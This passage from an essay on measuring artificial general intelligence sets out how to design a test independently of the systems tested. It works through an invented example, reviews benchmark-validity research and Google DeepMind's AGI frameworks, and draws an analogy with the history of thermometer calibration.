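Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and says that other people need to apply the framework before it counts as validated. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because a claim that AI outperforms people on many tasks was always likely to do best under definitions that count task performance. A claim about how quickly AI learns would probably have done better under the last family of definitions.

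Some of the evidence is out of date too. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra has since scored 95% on that test. A new assessment might reach a different verdict on learning efficiency, but would probably remain undecided on labour. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists as a test of professional work. This was higher than the other models in the comparison, but OpenAI gives no human score, so the result doesn't show whether Astra outperforms the people who do such work.

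The audit is useful even without the scores. OpenAI wrote its charter and can rewrite it. Two companies with opposing interests set the profit threshold, which is better than one company setting its own terms, but the public learned of it only from leaked documents. The expert panel would have provided an outside check, but the companies removed its role six months after announcing it, before OpenAI had declared anything for it to verify. Marcus and Brundage published their terms, named a date and agreed to let others judge. Huang's post can't be audited in this way because it doesn't define AGI.

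## How to specify a test independently of the systems tested

A tester can settle even more in advance than Marcus and Brundage did for their bet, in eight steps:

1. State what the test should measure and what it leaves out.
2. Define the range of possible tasks and a rule for drawing a sample from it.
3. Write the questions and marking rules, and seal them.
4. Try the test on cases where people already agree on the answer.
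5. List other explanations for a high or low score, and what each one predicts.
6. Fix the pass mark, and the result that would count against the claim.
7. Have outsiders run the test.
8. Say in advance when the test may change.

Suppose that Hill, who trusts written exams, and Marsh, who trusts tests in unfamiliar kitchens, agree to design a test together. They choose to measure the learning of new skills, which they both care about. The figures below are invented, but a real tester would face the same decisions.

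### Stating the claim

Hill and Marsh begin with one sentence: "A system that passes can learn unfamiliar skills at a computer, from a half-hour lesson, as well as the median adult." They also list what this leaves out, including physical skills, general knowledge and memory over weeks. Marsh has given up the kitchen tasks and Hill the exams. A pass won't show that a system is generally intelligent, and they agree not to claim that it does.

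Social scientists have long had to measure ideas whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should adopt social scientists' methods. They distinguish between four things: everything people mean by a word, the explicit definition a researcher adopts, the instruments that put that definition into practice, and the resulting measurements. Hill and Marsh disagreed about which definition to adopt, but they argued by building rival instruments. Writing the definition down separately also allows people to challenge it even if they could never build a benchmark themselves.

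How much evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which the tester has to infer. They imagine an AI system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second claim goes much further beyond the scores, so it needs much more support. The first also needs some support, since the Olympiad is for school pupils and doesn't require linear algebra.

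Salaudeen and colleagues add that a test too narrow to support a broad claim may still support a more modest one. This advice is useful for companies announcing high benchmark scores.

### Drawing and sealing the tasks

Hill and Marsh could now each suggest thirty skills, but they would probably choose ones that suit their own expectations. Many benchmark designers choose no more carefully. Bean and colleagues began their review of language-model benchmarks with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and human reviewers narrowed those to 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper.

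Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined range. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and 27.0% did so partly. Only 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The same review also found contested definitions and missing evidence of construct validity. The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, since two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

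Convenient data can subtly mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't measure how well it handles awkward ones.

Hill and Marsh therefore take their range of tasks from the adult-education catalogues of ten cities, which weren't written with AI in mind. They remove the physical courses, which leaves 1,200 in six groups, including languages, record-keeping and games. A public lottery then picks 20 courses from each group.

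A language model has probably read about all 120 skills, so the writers invent a counterpart for each. A course in shorthand becomes one in a made-up shorthand, and a course in bookkeeping becomes one in the tax rules of an imaginary country. Each skill gets a half-hour lesson and 20 questions with marking rules. Hill and Marsh use 60 of the skills, ten from each group, and hold back the other 60 for later.

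Secrecy matters because models learn from published questions. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Hill and Marsh also publish a digital fingerprint of their files, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single question. After the test, anyone can use it to check that Hill and Marsh didn't rewrite the questions to suit the results.

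The score is the gain from the lesson:

gain = percentage correct with the lesson − percentage correct without it

If a system's gain varies between skills with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on its average gain is about 5 points with 60 skills (1.96 × 20/√60) and about 12 points with ten.

### Trying the test on agreed cases

Hill and Marsh start with narrow programs. They learn very little from a chess program, because it can't answer any of the questions, so they write a program that finds the worked example most like each question and repeats its answer with small changes. Everybody agrees that this program can't learn a skill, but it gains 35 points on average. It gains 95 points on 20 of the skills, because the questions are too similar to the examples, and only 5 on the other 40.

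They replace those 20 skills with others drawn by lottery from the same groups, and the program's gain falls to 5 points. Then they publish a new fingerprint. The change is legitimate because no system whose ability is in dispute has taken the test yet.

Next they pay 300 adults to work through the 60 skills over two weeks, half with the lesson and half without. The median adult gets 22% without the lesson and 72% with it, a gain of 50 points. On a shortened version, twelve-year-olds gain 40 points and eight-year-olds 24. Older children are generally better at learning skills of this kind, so the gains are in the expected order.

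Hill worries that the youngest children couldn't read the lessons. Another group of eight-year-olds gains 27 points when someone reads the lessons aloud to them, so reading ability explains only a small part of the difference.

Hill and Marsh also check what the gains correlate with. Among the adults, the gains correlate at 0.5 with employers' reports of how fast each person learned a new job, and at only 0.1 with typing speed. Psychologists call agreement with related measures convergent validity, and independence from unrelated ones discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

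These checks help estimate how often a system without the ability would pass, which the likelihood ratio depends on. But neither the children nor the copying program is much like a language model, so the checks can't establish measurement invariance between people and models.

### Controls after Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German horse called Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recounts that his owner was unconsciously giving him subtle cues to the right answer. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have exposed this, because Hans would have tapped correctly whether he was adding or reading his owner's cues.

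The psychologist Oskar Pfungst distinguished between the two explanations by changing the test conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Animal psychologists learned to keep the right answer from the experimenter, or to keep the experimenter out of the animal's sight.

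AI systems have relied on accidental cues too. The Yale Review describes a neural network that distinguished malignant skin lesions from harmless ones very accurately. It was also more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. A tester who suspected this could have photographed the same lesions with and without a ruler.

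Hill and Marsh give some systems a version of the lesson with one rule changed. In the imaginary country, for example, a tax of 12% becomes 15%. They write down beforehand what each explanation of a high score predicts:

| Explanation | Score without the lesson | Answers after the changed lesson |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from the lesson | Low | Follow the new rule |
| It already knew a similar skill | High | Often follow the old rule |
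| It copies the nearest example | Low | Follow the new rule only where an example shows it |
| It saw the sealed questions | High | Match the old marking rules |

Prior knowledge and leaked questions would produce similar results here. Hill and Marsh can distinguish them by using some of the 60 skills they locked away. A leak of the questions in use wouldn't help a system with those skills, but prior knowledge of similar skills would.

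### Fair comparison between people and machines

A low score also needs explaining. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they show on a particular occasion. A tired person who makes a grammatical mistake hasn't forgotten the language. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. He wants comparisons to be "species-fair", so that superficial limits on what either side can show aren't mistaken for deep differences in ability.

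*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that extra demands can hide a model's ability. Hill and Marsh therefore begin with a trivial exercise in which the system copies a word into a box and presses a button. If it can't do that, its score doesn't show whether it can learn.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that a program, unlike a person, can repeat a task many times without tiring, so Hill and Marsh give the adults regular breaks. Testing real adults also guards against what *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring non-humans against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a critic who demanded 95% after each lesson would be asking for far more than the median adult's 72%.

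Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. They point out that if a system could search the web during a test of historical memory, the test would measure its ability to search.

Identical conditions aren't always fair, though, since a model that handles only text can't use a diagram. Hill and Marsh let each side receive the lesson in a form it can use, provided the content is the same. They are stricter about tools, allowing every participant a notepad and a calculator but no internet access.

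### Evidence from inside the model

Bean and colleagues observe that two systems can give the same answers in different ways, and that for many abilities the way matters as much as the answer. Researchers can examine and alter a model's internals much more freely than a brain's. Suppose they find the part of the network that seems to represent the imaginary country's 12% tax. If they change it to represent 15% and the model's answers change to match, this is good evidence that the model was applying the rule rather than recalling finished answers. If the answers don't change, the result is less informative, because the researchers may have found the wrong part.

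Evidence of this kind is most useful for choosing between explanations that the testers have already listed. It can make a test circular if the testers insist on a particular mechanism. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) studied visual puzzles that earlier researchers thought required feedback, meaning signals sent from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Their results suggest that feedback might not be necessary. A tester who had required it could have rejected a system that solved the puzzles.

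### Pass marks, examiners and revisions

The median adult gained 50 points and the margin of error is 5, so Hill and Marsh count a gain of 55 or more as support for their claim, 45 or less as evidence against it, and anything in between as undecided. By these rules, 37% of the adults would pass, 37% would fail and 26% would be undecided. Failing therefore shows only that a system learns less well than the median adult, not that it can't learn.

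They also treat the test as inconclusive if a system scores above 40% without the lessons, because such a score means the skills weren't new to it.

An exam board with no stake in the result runs the test. The developer submits a fixed version of the system and its harness, gets one attempt, and agrees that the board will publish the result whatever it is. Many leading models run only on their developers' own computers, so a developer can see the questions as soon as the test begins, and the board can't reuse them for that developer's next model.

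Two systems take the test:

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 22% | 72% | 50 |
| System A | 20% | 78% | 58 |
| System B | 61% | 86% | 25 |

System A passes. After the changed lessons, it also follows the new rule on most of the affected questions, which is evidence that it learned from the lessons.

System B would have come first in an ordinary exam, with 86%. It gained only 25 points from the lessons, but that doesn't show that it learns badly, since it had only 39 points left to gain. Hill and Marsh had agreed beforehand to treat the test as inconclusive for any system that scored above 40% without the lessons, as B did. Without that rule, B's supporters could have cited the 86% and its critics the 25-point gain.

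Finally, the board may revise the test once a year, and only if questions have leaked, the marking is wrong, or someone has shown that a system without the ability can pass. It may not revise the test because a particular system passed or failed. Every published score names the version of the test, and recent systems take both the old and new versions. A published rule like this would have given critics less reason for suspicion when ARC Prize changed its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3.

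### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind has come closer to this procedure over time. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presented the scale from "emerging" to "superhuman". Shane Legg and two of his co-authors on that paper also worked on the cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026.

| | Levels of AGI (2023) | Cognitive framework (2026) |
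|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition |
| Tasks | No list, but a plan for a benchmark that people keep adding to | Private tasks for each faculty, with independent checks |
| People for comparison | Adults who have the relevant skill | A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education |
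| Result | A level | A profile showing how the system compares with people on each faculty |
| Pass mark for AGI | Left open | None |

Changing the comparison group can greatly affect a system's percentile. Suppose that one adult in ten can program, and an AI system programs better than half of those who can. The system is at the 50th percentile among programmers, which is just enough for the "competent" level on that task, but at the 95th percentile among all adults.

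Morris and colleagues called their ratings of existing chatbots approximate. They thought a system should have to pass a very high share of the tasks at a given level, though not all of them, but they declined to name a figure. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that their framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels, and that choosing the benchmarks and certifying the results remain linked to DeepMind.

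The 2026 framework partly answers this by requiring a third party to audit the tasks and the results. DeepMind also invited outsiders to help write the tests through a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). But DeepMind still wrote the list of faculties, and its parent company sells AI models.

The 2026 list includes controlling a body or a robot, a change that would please Marsh. The 2023 paper said that physical tasks should not be a prerequisite for AGI, after noting that AI's physical abilities seemed to lag behind its other abilities. The new list doesn't cover touch, smell or temperature sensing in detail, though the 2026 paper says these could be useful for cooking.

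The framework was still a plan when it was published. Its example profiles describe three imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They also say that a system that lags behind humans on even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means scoring below the median, most people would fail too, because few score at or above the median on every faculty. The framework has no pass mark, so a company could still announce AGI based on almost any profile.

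### What the test writers already know

Some designers publish their tests instead of keeping them secret. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) lists twelve requirements that any generally intelligent system supposedly has to meet, with a test for each. Together the tests form the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB). The system receives streams of meaningless ten-bit signals and has to learn to predict the next signal. In one test, it sees patterns that move one place to the right at each step, and has to apply the same rule to a pattern it has never seen. It must pass all twelve tests, most of which run 5,000 times with no failures allowed.

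According to Šprogar, a pass is meaningful only if the system's developers didn't know the tests. To show why, Šprogar built a learner from ordinary components and adjusted it whenever it failed, until it passed all twelve tests. None of the components referred explicitly to a test, but one favoured explanations in which the whole pattern had shifted. Šprogar says the learner isn't intelligent in any meaningful sense.

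Šprogar had said that an unintelligent system that met all twelve requirements would refute the theory. The learner doesn't refute it by that standard, because it passed the tests without meeting the requirements behind them. The distinction is fair, since a finite test can only approximate a general requirement, but it makes the theory hard to refute. One requirement is that a system start with no knowledge of its surroundings, which Šprogar concedes no test can verify. This requirement also rules out pretrained language models, whatever they can do. Another is that every input leave a permanent trace, which no system with a fixed amount of memory can satisfy exactly.

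Sealed questions keep developers from tailoring a system to the test, but they don't stop test writers from knowing about the systems. Hill and Marsh invented new skills because they knew that language models had been trained on text about real ones. They left out physical skills partly because few AI systems have a body. Someone designing a test in 1950 might have used real skills and included physical ones.

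This knowledge doesn't have to make their test circular. They can ask whether their reason for each choice would still hold if people and AI systems swapped scores. A skill should be new to whoever takes the test, so Hill and Marsh would also have to exclude people who already knew the made-up shorthand. Leaving out games because models have become good at them would fail this check, as would keeping only skills that current models can't learn. Leaving out physical skills is harder to defend as a neutral choice, but it does no harm if the claim leaves them out too.

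It also helps that Hill and Marsh, like Marcus and Brundage, expect different results from each other, though they may still share an assumption that neither notices.

### How thermometers were corrected

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature. To show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the true temperatures, which required a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they managed without one.

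People first judged temperature by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. But touch was good enough to show that the liquid in a glass tube generally rose when things got warmer. The tube gave steadier results than the hand, so people came to trust it when the two disagreed, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with touch.

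Thermometer makers needed fixed points, such as the temperatures at which water freezes and boils, to mark a scale on the tube. But the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and other conditions. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water, whose temperature was more stable. Even then, mercury and alcohol thermometers that gave the same readings at both fixed points gave different readings in between.

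In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming how any substance expands. He reasoned that an object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities, though this didn't prove that their readings were correct. Chang uses the term "epistemic iteration" for this process, in which scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

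Intelligence testing has gone through some of the same stages. Everyday judgements of who is clever are like touch, and test scores sometimes correct them. Among people, scores on different tests correlate, rise through childhood and help predict how well someone will do at school. Psychologists can check a new test against these regularities.

Far fewer regularities connect people with AI systems. A hot stone and a cold bucket of water left in contact reach the same temperature, although they are made of different materials. No similar process relates a person's intelligence to a model's. Abilities that go together in people can also be separate in models, as repeating digits forwards and backwards were. Correlations among models are little help, since developers may have produced them by training for the same benchmarks.

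Testers can still use Regnault's method. Suppose Hill and Marsh give their one-sentence claim and their rules to a second team, which draws its own skills and writes its own questions without seeing theirs. On the second test, the median adult gains 51 points, almost the same as before, but System A gains only 34 instead of 58. The two tests give similar results for people but not for A, so at least one of them is not measuring A's ability to learn new skills in general. The teams would have to find out what differs between their tests before anyone cited A's pass.

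If A gained 57 points on the second test, its score would not seem to depend on one team's choice of skills and questions. Both teams could still have made the same mistake, so a third team might teach the skills differently, for example by letting learners discover the rules by trial and error. If people and AI systems ranked similarly across many such tests, the ability to learn new skills would start to seem measurable in both. General intelligence would be harder to establish this way, because the teams would first have to agree on which other abilities it includes.
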